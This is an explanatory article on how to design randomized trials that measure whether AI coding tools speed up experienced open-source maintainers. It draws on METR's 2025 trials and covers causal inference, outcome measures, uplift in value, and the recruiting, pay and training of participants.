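# Designing randomized trials of AI coding assistance in developers' own repositories

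## What these trials are and the background they assume

In a randomized trial of AI coding assistance, software developers do some of their tasks with AI tools and some without, and researchers assign each task by coin flip. The aim is to find out whether AI changes the time programming takes, and by how much. In the trials described here, developers work in their own repositories, the collections of code they maintain and know well. The main examples come from METR, a non-profit research institute that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems. METR's early-2025 trial ran from February to June 2025, and its late-2025 trial began that August. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reprints the recruiting material for the early-2025 trial, in which METR explained that it wanted in particular to know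 when AI might greatly speed up research on AI itself.

The effect of AI on a task is the difference between the time a developer takes with AI and the time the same developer would take without it. A trial can measure only one of these times for each task. If a developer fixes a bug in 50 minutes with AI, nobody can measure how long the fix would have taken without AI, because the developer has already fixed the bug.

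### Random assignment

Statisticians describe this difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Each task has two: Y(1), the time it takes if the developer may use AI, and Y(0), the time it takes if not. The effect of AI on the task is Y(1) − Y(0), but a researcher can observe only one of the two (Rubin, 2008, *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*). The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that Athey and Imbens (2016) also use in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*.

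Having a developer do the same task twice does not solve the problem. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, gives the example of a person whose headache persisted without aspirin on one occasion and went away with aspirin on another. The person before and the person after count as two different units in the comparison, and the second headache might have gone away without the aspirin. The problem is worse in programming because a developer who gets the same bug again already knows where it is.

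Records of ordinary work do not help much either, because people choose when to use a tool. Ding illustrates the problem with two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. The first succeeded in 78% of patients and the second in 83%, yet the first did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because three-quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Similarly, developers' logs will make AI look slow if they keep it for long, tangled bugs and fast if they use it for quick chores, whatever its actual effect on their speed.

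Assigning treatment by expected benefit can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average, where higher is better. A "perfect doctor" who knows how each patient will respond treats only those who will gain, and the treated patients end up 2.17 points above the untreated. A clueless doctor who flips a coin for each patient gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect.

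The coin flip works because its result doesn't depend on the patient or the task. Athey and Imbens define a randomized experiment as one in which the researcher controls the assignment and it does not depend on any characteristic of the units, observed or unobserved. Hard tasks are then as likely as easy ones to land in a given group. On average the groups differ only in whether the developer could use AI, although in a trial of a few hundred tasks one group may be somewhat harder by luck. The units that receive the thing under study form the treatment group, here the AI-allowed tasks, and the rest form the control group, here the AI-disallowed tasks. Dividing the average time in the treatment group by the average time in the control group and subtracting one gives the change in average completion time, though the effect on any single task remains unknown. A value of −20% means that tasks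 took a fifth less time with AI, and +20% means that they took a fifth longer.

METR's early-2025 trial tested the effect of permission to use AI. On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. On AI-disallowed tasks, Becker and colleagues prohibited all generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of access to AI and developers' judgement about when to use it, and that judgement can be poor.

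The arithmetic depends on two assumptions, which Ding sets out in general form and which these trials may not fully meet. The first is that the treatment comes in a single well-defined version. A study of smoking and lung cancer, for example, has difficulty if the type of cigarette matters. "Any AI tool" covers very different products, and they change within months, so a result applies to the tools available at the time of the trial. The second assumption is that the assignment of one unit does not affect the outcome of another. A developer who learns how a module works with an AI tool's help on Monday may use that knowledge in an AI-disallowed task on Tuesday.

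Developers' performance in the control condition can also change over time. Nate Rush, who led the early-2025 trial with Joel Becker, made this point in a reply that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. Developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at programming without it. A trial would then show a larger gain from AI even if the AI were no better.

Randomization makes for a fair comparison among the tasks and people in a trial, but it doesn't make them typical of those outside it. Partly for this reason, the economist Angus Deaton has argued that evidence from randomized experiments deserves no special priority. Athey and Imbens give experiments a special role but accept that people who consent to one may not resemble those who refuse. This has become a practical obstacle for trials of AI coding tools. METR (2026) reports that a growing share of developers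 would not want to do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid.

### How open-source work proceeds

METR's participants work on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. The people who change the code are called contributors. Maintainers are contributors with lasting responsibility for the repository. They write code, review other people's changes and decide which ones to accept.

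Work usually starts from an issue, which describes a task such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. One issue in the early-2025 trial concerned stdlib, a large library of ready-made functions for JavaScript. Its function for splitting text into sentences mishandled repeated punctuation. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned the greeting as one sentence and each leftover exclamation mark as a separate sentence. Before the coin flip, the developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to the AI-disallowed condition.

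When a fix is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code in the repository. Another contributor, often a maintainer, reviews it by reading and testing the code, checking for correctness, performance and the project's style. The reviewer may ask for more work. In pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis, one contributor proposed a fix to keep correlation values between −1 and 1, and the reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Once the contributor has dealt with the comments, someone merges the change into the repository and closes the issue. But some projects have a single contributor, and some merge changes without review.

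The stdlib developer spent 24 minutes getting to the pull request and no time on changes after review. That is well under half the time forecast without AI, and well under the time forecast with it. AI might have cut the time to 15 minutes or raised it to 40. A single issue cannot show which, so a trial needs hundreds of issues.

Review time matters when measuring AI's effect because AI can shift effort from writing code to checking it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but with AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study did not assign the tools at random, and companies differ from open-source projects, but the result is still a good reason to keep recording time spent after a pull request is opened.

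### The kinds of AI tool

AI coding tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and code and can produce both. The tools differ mainly in how much of the work the developer hands over.

Autocomplete hands the least work to the AI. Code editors have long offered to finish names that already exist in the code, which needs no LLM. LLM-based autocomplete proposes new code as the developer types. After the opening line of a function called `add_two_numbers(a, b)`, it would suggest the body, `return a + b`. The early-2025 trial allowed the older kind in AI-disallowed work but barred the LLM-based kind, so following the rules depended partly on which kind of autocomplete a developer used, and many programmers barely notice using the feature.

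With a chat tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the developer describes a problem on a web page and gets back an explanation or a piece of code. The tool usually works from whatever the developer pastes in. An agent inside the editor uses much the same underlying models, but it can also access the code directly, run it and test it. Cursor, the editor that most participants in the early-2025 trial used for AI-allowed work, is a modified version of the widely used editor VS Code. Its agent can search the repository, read documentation, run commands and edit files, and it then displays the proposed changes for the developer to accept or reject.

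Other agents can work for long stretches with little supervision. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, spread among open-source developers during 2025. A developer can give such an agent a task and turn to something else, or run several agents at once, which makes time per task ambiguous. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer fixes an unrelated bug, the task takes 40 minutes of elapsed time but perhaps five minutes of the developer's attention. Some participants in the late-2025 trial told METR that this made it hard to report their time.

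### Why a developer's own repository is a distinct setting

Researchers tested AI coding tools before METR did, often on artificial exercises such as writing a basic web server to pass automatic tests. Work in one's own repository differs in several ways, most of which affect how much an AI tool can help.

The developer already knows the code. Participants in the early-2025 trial had worked on their repositories for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits, or recorded changes, so a tool had less to add. One participant found AI "super helpful" for writing a kind of test that was new to them, while another thought that no agent could outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed developers more on issues where the developers rated their previous exposure as high. They call this moderate evidence, and it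 covers only the latter half of the issues because they did not ask for the ratings earlier.

Much of what developers know is also not written down. One participant described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developers knew what data would pass through the code, but the model lacked this knowledge, and it was hard to put into a prompt. Another participant said that AI often behaved like a newcomer to the project and made its edits in the wrong place. Newcomers could easily make mistakes in these repositories, which on average were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

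Finished work also has to meet the project's standards. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could often write the core of a solution to issues from several of these repositories without human help. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Such work might have passed an automatic check of the core function, but a reviewer in one of these projects would have sent it back.

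Finally, the tasks are work that somebody wants done. About half of the issues in the early-2025 trial were not on the project's public list and existed only in the developer's own plans for the trial, but all were changes the developer wanted to contribute, and all went through the project's usual review. Participants therefore have a reason besides pay to do the work properly. They also choose the tasks, so they can hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI.

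These features make the setting realistic but narrow. A result from experts in large, old repositories gives little information about beginners or about experts starting a new project. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large time savings from AI on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

### METR's two trials

In the early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 issues. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The late-2025 trial had 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks, and the participants used newer tools. METR published its results in February 2026. Tasks took 18% less time with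 AI allowed among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less among the 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, chiefly because developers who did not want to work without AI did not take part or held back tasks, and it thinks the true saving was probably larger. It has since tried designs without an AI-free condition. The most recent, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), was a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of two AI models.

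## Choosing what to measure: time per task, output or value

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to choose an outcome, the quantity they will compare between the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed conditions. They can time developers on tasks chosen before randomization, count output such as commits, pull requests or lines of code, or try to estimate the value of the work. The estimated effect of AI can differ greatly depending on the outcome, even for the same developers using the same tools.

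### Time on a fixed set of tasks

The easiest way to hold the work constant is to give everyone the same task. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, which tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, when it was an autocomplete tool. They recruited 95 freelance programmers, randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The server had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, but it didn't have to handle real network traffic. They measured the time from when a participant received the starter code to when their program first passed all twelve automatic tests. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a 56% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

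People often quote this result as "56% faster", which is ambiguous. A 56% cut in time means that developers worked about 2.3 times as fast (161/71), and this factor is the uplift in time.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial, run in summer 2024 with 96 Google engineers on a task closer to their jobs. Each engineer started from ten files containing 474 lines of code, added a service to log messages from a fictional product, and updated the tests until they all passed. Engineers with three of Google's internal AI features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the tools cut the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more, which includes zero.

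In both trials, automated tests decided when the task was done, so a participant gained nothing by writing extra code. But each trial covered a single task, in code the participants had not worked on before. Peng and colleagues warn that the benefit may differ for other tasks, and they did not examine the quality of the code.

METR's early-2025 trial used real work, and developers described each issue before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. The result of the flip could therefore affect how long an issue took but not which issues were on the list. Becker and colleagues compared this design with six earlier studies, each of which used either artificial tasks or an outcome that AI could alter without making anyone more productive. METR's safeguard is incomplete, because an issue's description leaves the developer some freedom over how much to do.

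Parallel agents are a further complication for time per task, and METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that many developers were using them.

### Counts of output

Timing requires every participant to cooperate on every task. Companies already record commits and pull requests, so a trial that counts these can cover thousands of developers without interrupting their work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from three experiments with Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each given access to some developers at random, or given it to some teams earlier than others. Across 4,867 developers, those who adopted Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 46%.

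Cui and colleagues treat each pull request as a completed task. They argue that its scope probably stays fairly stable within a company, because company habits shape it. AI could change those habits, though. Suppose a developer would normally submit a bug fix, its tests and its documentation as one pull request. If an AI tool drafts each part separately, the developer may submit three, which triples the count without any added benefit to the project.

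Different counts from the same experiment can also give different results. At Accenture, pull requests rose by 18% and commits fell by 4%, though neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Builds, which are attempts to compile the code, rose by 92%, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. One explanation Cui and colleagues consider is that developers were accepting Copilot's suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked. If so, a company that counted only builds would mistake trial and error for output. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, which could indicate better code, although smaller pull requests would also be easier to approve.

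Lines of code are the easiest count to inflate, because AI tools often write more code than a person would for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work on AI-allowed issues, even though those issues took 19% longer. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that the ten developers who had completed pull requests in both conditions added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per pull request when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). If METR had chosen lines of code as its outcome, it would have reported a large gain from AI. Some of the extra code may have been useful, such as more thorough tests, but a line count doesn't distinguish useful code from padding.

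Software has no standard unit of size. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, makes this point about features, bugs, user stories and pull requests. Using the design of METR's trial, Shore proposes that companies have developers estimate how long each task will take before they know whether they may use AI. The company then compares the ratio of actual to estimated time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't. Developers usually underestimate, but that matters little if they do so by a similar amount in both conditions.

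### From code to finished software

Even an accurate count of code can overstate the gain if the code then waits in a queue. Chen and Stratton tracked work at their 718 firms past the coding stage, using records that run to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. There was no statistically significant rise in resolved issues, which in these records means work that has gone live, or in completed epics, the larger projects that issues belong to. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

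One possible explanation is that firms began putting more work into each issue, so the count hid a real gain. Chen and Stratton tested this by using machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. They attribute the gap to the extra burden that agents placed on code review. The firms chose when to adopt, so these figures measure the effect of AI only if early and late adopters would otherwise have changed similarly.

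Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who adopted tools in 2022 and 2025 with similarly active developers a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both supervised and autonomous agents, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the previous level, commits to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, projects worked on to 1.5 times and releases to 1.3 times. New apps also became more common in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces examined. This study is not a randomized trial either, and many releases in public repositories are hobby projects. Still, the measured increase would be dozens of times larger in lines of code than in releases.

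Converting a count into value therefore takes strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what this might mean for the value of a researcher's work. The model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and a line of code is as useful as it used to be. The estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's rough central figure from the early-2025 trial, and AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Demirer and colleagues found a smaller effect on releases than on lines of code, so even the lower figures may be too high, although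 a research company may use its extra code better than the average developer on GitHub.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Shore defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent, with speed as only one component. A developer who finishes every task in half the time may produce more or less than twice the value, because people change what they work on when some kinds of work take less time. METR separated three measures of uplift in May 2026 to account for this difference.

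Old tasks are the ones a person would do on a typical day without access to AI. New tasks are the ones the same person chooses with access to AI, including any they still do by hand. Uplift on old tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, and uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for new tasks. Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI divided by the value of what they would produce without it, and they can choose different tasks in each case. METR writes these ratios as percentage gains, so an uplift of 1.5 is +50%.

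In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. To find the uplift in value, we need to know how much the engineer cares about each kind of work. METR supposes that

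value = √(documents × pull requests).

Under this formula, doubling both kinds of work doubles the value. The engineer does best by splitting the day evenly, with or without AI. If AI doubles only one kind of work, value rises by 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66. Without AI, the engineer would need to work about 11.3 hours instead of eight to produce the same value.

The three measures differ more when AI's effect is more uneven across tasks. Suppose a document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one. In ten hours, an engineer used to write five documents and one pull request, and now writes five of each. The old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of ten, an uplift of 67%. The new tasks would take thirty hours without AI instead of ten, an uplift of 200%. Value rises from √5 to 5, an uplift of 124%.

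*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the conditions under which uplift in value must lie between the other two. The person must know how much AI helps on each task and divide their time to produce the most value. Value must also grow in proportion to the work, so that doing 10% more of everything produces 10% more value. In the eight-hour example, the engineer with AI could finish the old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. That day would be worth 33% more than the old one, so the day the engineer chooses must be worth at least that much. Without AI, the new tasks would take twelve hours, so two-thirds of them would fit into the day. The engineer chose the old tasks instead, so those must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new ones, and the new day is worth at most one and a half times the old. Economists use the same reasoning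 to put limits on the rise in the cost of living when shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper.

The order can change if people misjudge where AI helps. Suppose the engineer in the eight-hour example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and moves two hours a day from pull requests to documents. The engineer now finishes six documents and four pull requests a day, which would take ten hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 25%, less than the 33% on old tasks. Value rises to √24, or about 4.9, an uplift of 22%, which is lower than both. Such mistakes are plausible, since developers in the early-2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR lists other reasons why the order might fail. People may use AI on a task in order to learn, they may lack a good incentive to be productive, and there is no standard way to divide a day's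 work into tasks.

### Tasks that exist only because AI made them cheap

The gap between time and value is widest for work that nobody would have done by hand. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could produce a working app in one attempt. Such an app would once have taken months, so the time saved looks enormous, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. Kwa describes similar cases at METR, including a tool to display the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

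A little of this work can account for most of the measured uplift in time. A developer might spend seven hours a day on tasks that AI does not affect and one hour on an app that would have taken 200 hours by hand. That day's tasks would take 207 hours without AI and take eight with it, an uplift in time of about 26. The developer chose the app over another hour of ordinary work, so it is presumably worth at least that hour, but it may not be worth much more. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift in time on the tasks people choose when they have AI can exceed uplift in value by any amount. Self-reports fit this account. The technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed between February and April 2026 reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times.

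### Tasks chosen by developers who already use AI

In METR's trials, developers listed their issues knowing that a coin flip would decide whether they could use AI on each one. A developer sure of having no AI would list old tasks, and one sure of having it would list new ones. A developer facing even odds has reason to choose tasks in between, and METR thinks it plausible that developers did so in both of its 2025 trials.

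The eight-hour example shows roughly how large the effect is. Before the coin flip, the engineer expects a pull request to take either an hour or half an hour, 45 minutes on average. If the engineer uses that average to plan a day split equally between the two kinds of work, the list will have four documents and five and a third pull requests. This list takes nine hours and 20 minutes without AI and six hours and 40 minutes with it, an uplift in time of 40%. That is close to the 41% uplift in value only by coincidence. For the engineer whose pull requests become five times as fast, the same calculation gives an uplift in time of 100%, well below the 124% uplift in value.

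Real lists will not follow this arithmetic exactly, and how close they are to old or new tasks will change with developers' habits. Fewer than half of the participants in the early-2025 trial had used Cursor before, so their lists were probably closer to old tasks. By late 2025 many developers had adopted agents and begun to plan their work around them, which would move their lists toward new tasks. Some of them also held back issues they did not want to do without AI, which moves the lists back toward old tasks. A difference between the two trials' results therefore reflects changes in the work as well as in the tools.

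### Matching the outcome to the question

The right outcome to measure depends on what the reader wants to find out. A maintainer who wants to know whether AI would help clear a backlog sooner needs completion times for issues from that backlog. Those issues should be chosen before anyone assigns them to a condition. A company that wants to know whether it would ship more software should count what reaches users, such as releases or live features. It should also assign whole teams to each condition, because one developer's extra pull requests take up reviewers' time that other developers need. Counts of lines and commits are mainly useful for finding the stage where work piles up.

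To learn how much more people can accomplish with AI, as METR wants to for AI research, researchers need to measure the uplift in value, which none of these trials does directly. The best available substitute is to time two lists of tasks, treating the result for the tasks developers would have done without AI as a lower limit and the result for the tasks they choose with AI as an upper limit. Those limits hold only if developers know which of their tasks AI speeds up.

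## Recruiting, paying and training experienced maintainers

To measure how long real issues take, researchers need developers who know a repository well, have several weeks of work waiting in it, and will accept random assignment of whether they can use AI on each issue. METR recruited 16 such developers for its early-2025 trial.

### Finding and screening candidates

Becker and colleagues at METR looked for candidates through METR staff's professional networks, Reddit forums for Python and machine learning, and GitHub. On GitHub, they searched the 250 most popular repositories and others with tags such as "llm" and "deep-learning", then emailed contributors who had made at least five commits in the previous three months.

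Some researchers object to emailing developers in this way. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on sampling software developers, points out that GitHub users may publish an address so that people can raise problems in the community with them privately, and that unwanted mail from researchers may lead them to remove it. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), a survey of open-source contributors, recruited through personal contacts and social media posts instead of collecting addresses from repositories, partly because collecting them can break platforms' terms of service and some data protection laws. A trial that needs only a few dozen people could do the same, but many of its participants would then be people close to the researchers.

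Candidates for METR's trial needed at least a year of professional experience as a software engineer and at least six months as an active maintainer of the repository they would work on. The repository had to be open source, with at least 3,000 lines of human-written code and at least 500 GitHub stars. METR's staff could admit a repository with fewer stars after reviewing it, since many good ones have few.

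Each candidate also needed a list of fairly independent tasks that would take between a few minutes and a few days each. Candidates could write the list for the trial, so maintainers who had not already written down their plans could still take part. METR asked for at least 20 hours of work over one or two months and preferred code relevant to AI research. METR did not require skill with AI tools.

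Fifty-one developers expressed interest through a survey. METR narrowed these to about 20 who had contributed substantially to their repositories and had time for the trial, and several of those soon dropped out for unrelated reasons. In a briefing written for outside forecasters during the trial, METR gave slightly different numbers: 50 survey responses, 31 introductory calls and 16 developers who went on to training. According to the briefing, about half of the people METR called had too little contribution experience or could not fit the schedule.

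METR also stopped collecting work from three developers and excluded their issues from all results, though it paid them in full. Two worked on repositories that had paused development indefinitely. The third had cheated widely in a first batch of issues, which in METR's usage means using AI on issues where it was disallowed. Excluding the first two is unlikely to bias the comparison, because the pauses presumably had nothing to do with AI. The effect of excluding the third is harder to judge, because someone who often uses AI when it is disallowed probably finds it unusually helpful, or at least believes so. Keeping this developer would have blurred the difference between the two conditions, but excluding them may have removed someone with a large gain from AI.

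### Who took part

The 16 remaining developers typically had more than a decade of software engineering experience. They had worked on their repositories for an average of five years, or 59% of the project's life. The 14 repositories averaged 23,000 stars and 710 contributors. They included GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, and Hugging Face's transformers, a popular library for running AI models.

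A few extreme cases pull the averages up. The library stdlib has about eight million lines of code, roughly half of the total for all 14 repositories. The average repository has 1.1 million lines, but the median has about 350,000. Transformers has 147,000 stars, compared with a median of about 6,000, but supplied two of the 246 issues. Becker and colleagues round each developer's commit count heavily to protect anonymity, but nine of the 16 were in the band around 300 commits and one was in the band around 30,000. So a typical participant had made a few hundred commits, compared with an average of 1,500. That is still enough to know a codebase well, and most participants ranked near the top of their project's contributors.

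Participants also completed very different numbers of issues, from two to 28. The five most active completed 112, or 46% of the total. The main result is an average over issues, so it depends much more on those five people than on the five who completed the fewest.

### Pay

METR paid developers $150 an hour for work on issues and for up to two hours spent listing them. The issues took about two hours each on average, for a total of roughly 490 hours, or $74,000. That is about $4,600 per developer, excluding calls and other overhead.

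The pay rate affects who takes part. Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for using financial incentives in software-engineering experimentation*, recommend basing fees on developers' wages, because low fees discourage the best-paid developers. They also reviewed 105 publications from 2020 and 2021 that described software-engineering experiments with human participants, and only 48 mentioned any incentive.

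Researchers have no standard way to choose a pay rate. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with help from AI, found that researchers had set base pay by rule of thumb in 83 of 97 cases. In 47 of 88 studies, they combined base pay with a bonus.

Participants were doing work they already wanted to do, so the money mainly compensated them for recording their screens, attending calls and giving up AI on about half of their issues. Developers who expect AI to save them a lot of time will want more money to give it up. METR paid only $50 an hour in the late-2025 trial and thinks the lower rate probably contributed to the selection effects there.

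METR also considered paying a bonus for each finished issue, which would reward fast work. But developers could earn more by splitting one issue into several or by lowering their standards. Splitting would do limited harm if it happened before the coin flip, because both conditions would get the smaller issues. Lower standards could bias the result, because an AI tool can quickly produce code that looks finished. A developer in a hurry might accept that code on AI-allowed issues but have no equally quick shortcut on the others, which would make AI look faster than it is at producing work of normal quality. Reviewers would catch some of the substandard work, but not all projects review every change.

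Developers paid by the hour earn more if they work slowly. The rate is the same with and without AI, so this biases the comparison little if developers slow down similarly in both conditions. If issues take 100 minutes without AI and 80 minutes with it, the change in completion time is −20%. If developers take a quarter longer on every issue, the times become 125 and 100 minutes, and the change is still −20%. If they add 20 minutes to every issue, the times become 120 and 100 minutes, and the change shrinks to −17%. The bias would be larger if developers dawdled more in one condition. This could happen with AI, because developers may pause while an agent finishes, and hourly pay gives them no financial reason to keep those pauses short. Becker and colleagues expect hourly pay to have had little effect beyond encouraging people to take part, but they did not vary the pay to test this.

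Other payment schemes also have problems. A fixed fee for completing the whole list would encourage developers to finish even the issues they disliked doing without AI, but also to rush. A bonus for beating their own forecasts would encourage them to inflate those forecasts, which researchers need to measure each issue's difficulty.

There is little experimental evidence on how much the payment scheme matters. *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (Bershadskyy et al., 2025) compared three ways of paying people to find bugs in code. One was independent of performance, one followed the mix of fixed pay and bonus that practitioners said they preferred, and one imitated the motives of open-source developers. Performance differed somewhat between the groups, but the differences were not statistically significant and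 the samples were small. In an accompanying survey, practitioners most often reported that their employers paid them a fixed amount. METR's hourly rate therefore resembles the way many professional programmers are paid, although many maintainers receive nothing for their open-source work.

### Training

METR trained each developer individually in a 30-minute call. Beforehand, the developer installed Cursor, set it up for their own repository and created an account with Loom, a screen-recording service. During the call, they had to open Cursor's agent, give it a relevant file, ask it to change that file, accept the change and undo it. METR considered a developer trained once they could prompt the agent and accept and undo its changes in their own code.

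Training people on their own code shows whether the tool works in the setting where they will use it. A very large repository or an unusual build system can cause problems that a prepared exercise would miss. But METR tested only whether developers could operate the tool. Using an agent well also requires judgement about which issues to give it, how much to explain and when to give up, and a developer could pass METR's test without that judgement. One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand.

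METR kept coaching developers during the trial. Its staff reviewed their notes and recordings and sent occasional tips, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files. Most developers also had one to four check-in calls.

More training might have produced a better result for AI, but the trial would then have measured a different effect. A company deciding whether to buy licences may want to know how AI affects its developers' work after half an hour of instruction, because that may be all they will get, while someone predicting how much AI could speed up research needs to know what practised users can do.

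### Were the participants too inexperienced?

Seven of the 16 participants (44%) had used Cursor before, and many critics of the trial have focused on the nine who had not. Willison (2025) argued on his blog that AI-assisted programming has a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that METR may mainly have measured developers slowing down while they learned it.

Nate Rush of METR replied that more than 90% of the participants already had reasonable experience prompting language models. Most also used VS Code, on which Cursor is based, and the usual view was that VS Code users could pick up Cursor easily. Before the result was known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about prompting. Rush also pointed out that some earlier studies had found time savings among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience could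 not easily explain why METR's result differed.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. In the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues, for example, participants used autocomplete on a short exercise. Accepting or ignoring a suggested line takes much less skill than directing an agent in a codebase of a million lines, so beginners could benefit from autocomplete but lose time with an agent.

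Rush's point about expectations has a similar limit. METR told its expert forecasters about the participants' experience, and they still predicted large time savings. The briefing understated that experience, giving a preliminary figure of 25% for previous use of Cursor. This suggests the experts did not expect inexperience to matter much, but they were wrong about the result and could have been wrong about this too.

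In their trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers with previous Cursor experience about as much as those without it. Previous experience with GitHub Copilot or chat tools also made no visible difference. However, developers chose for themselves whether to use Cursor before the trial, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the kind of code they write.

To check whether developers improved during the trial, they also left out each developer's first AI-allowed issues. The slowdown was similar even without the first eight. If developers had only needed a few hours to learn the basics, the slowdown should have shrunk. But according to the counts for each developer, only nine people completed more than eight AI-allowed issues, and together they had 29 left out of the original 136. An estimate from so few issues could easily miss a moderate improvement.

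A third analysis grouped issues by the developer's hours of Cursor use, counting both earlier use and time on AI-allowed issues in the trial. There was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Above 50 hours, AI appeared to reduce completion time by about 25%, but this estimate came from a single developer. Willison cited this developer in support of the learning-curve theory, and Becker and colleagues thought it plausible that very experienced users could gain.

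This evidence has since weakened. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. In a footnote to the revised paper, Becker and colleagues report that moving the developer's issues into the group above 50 hours changes that group's estimate from a saving of about 25% to roughly zero. They left the original chart unchanged to treat all developers' reports the same way.

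The trial provides almost no information about what happens after 50 hours, because it has only one developer who gained and one who lost. It could not have provided much more, since participants completed an average of only 8.5 AI-allowed issues each, or about 17 hours of work. Rush accepts that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours. The data therefore suggest that a short period of practice would not have removed the slowdown, but long practice might have.

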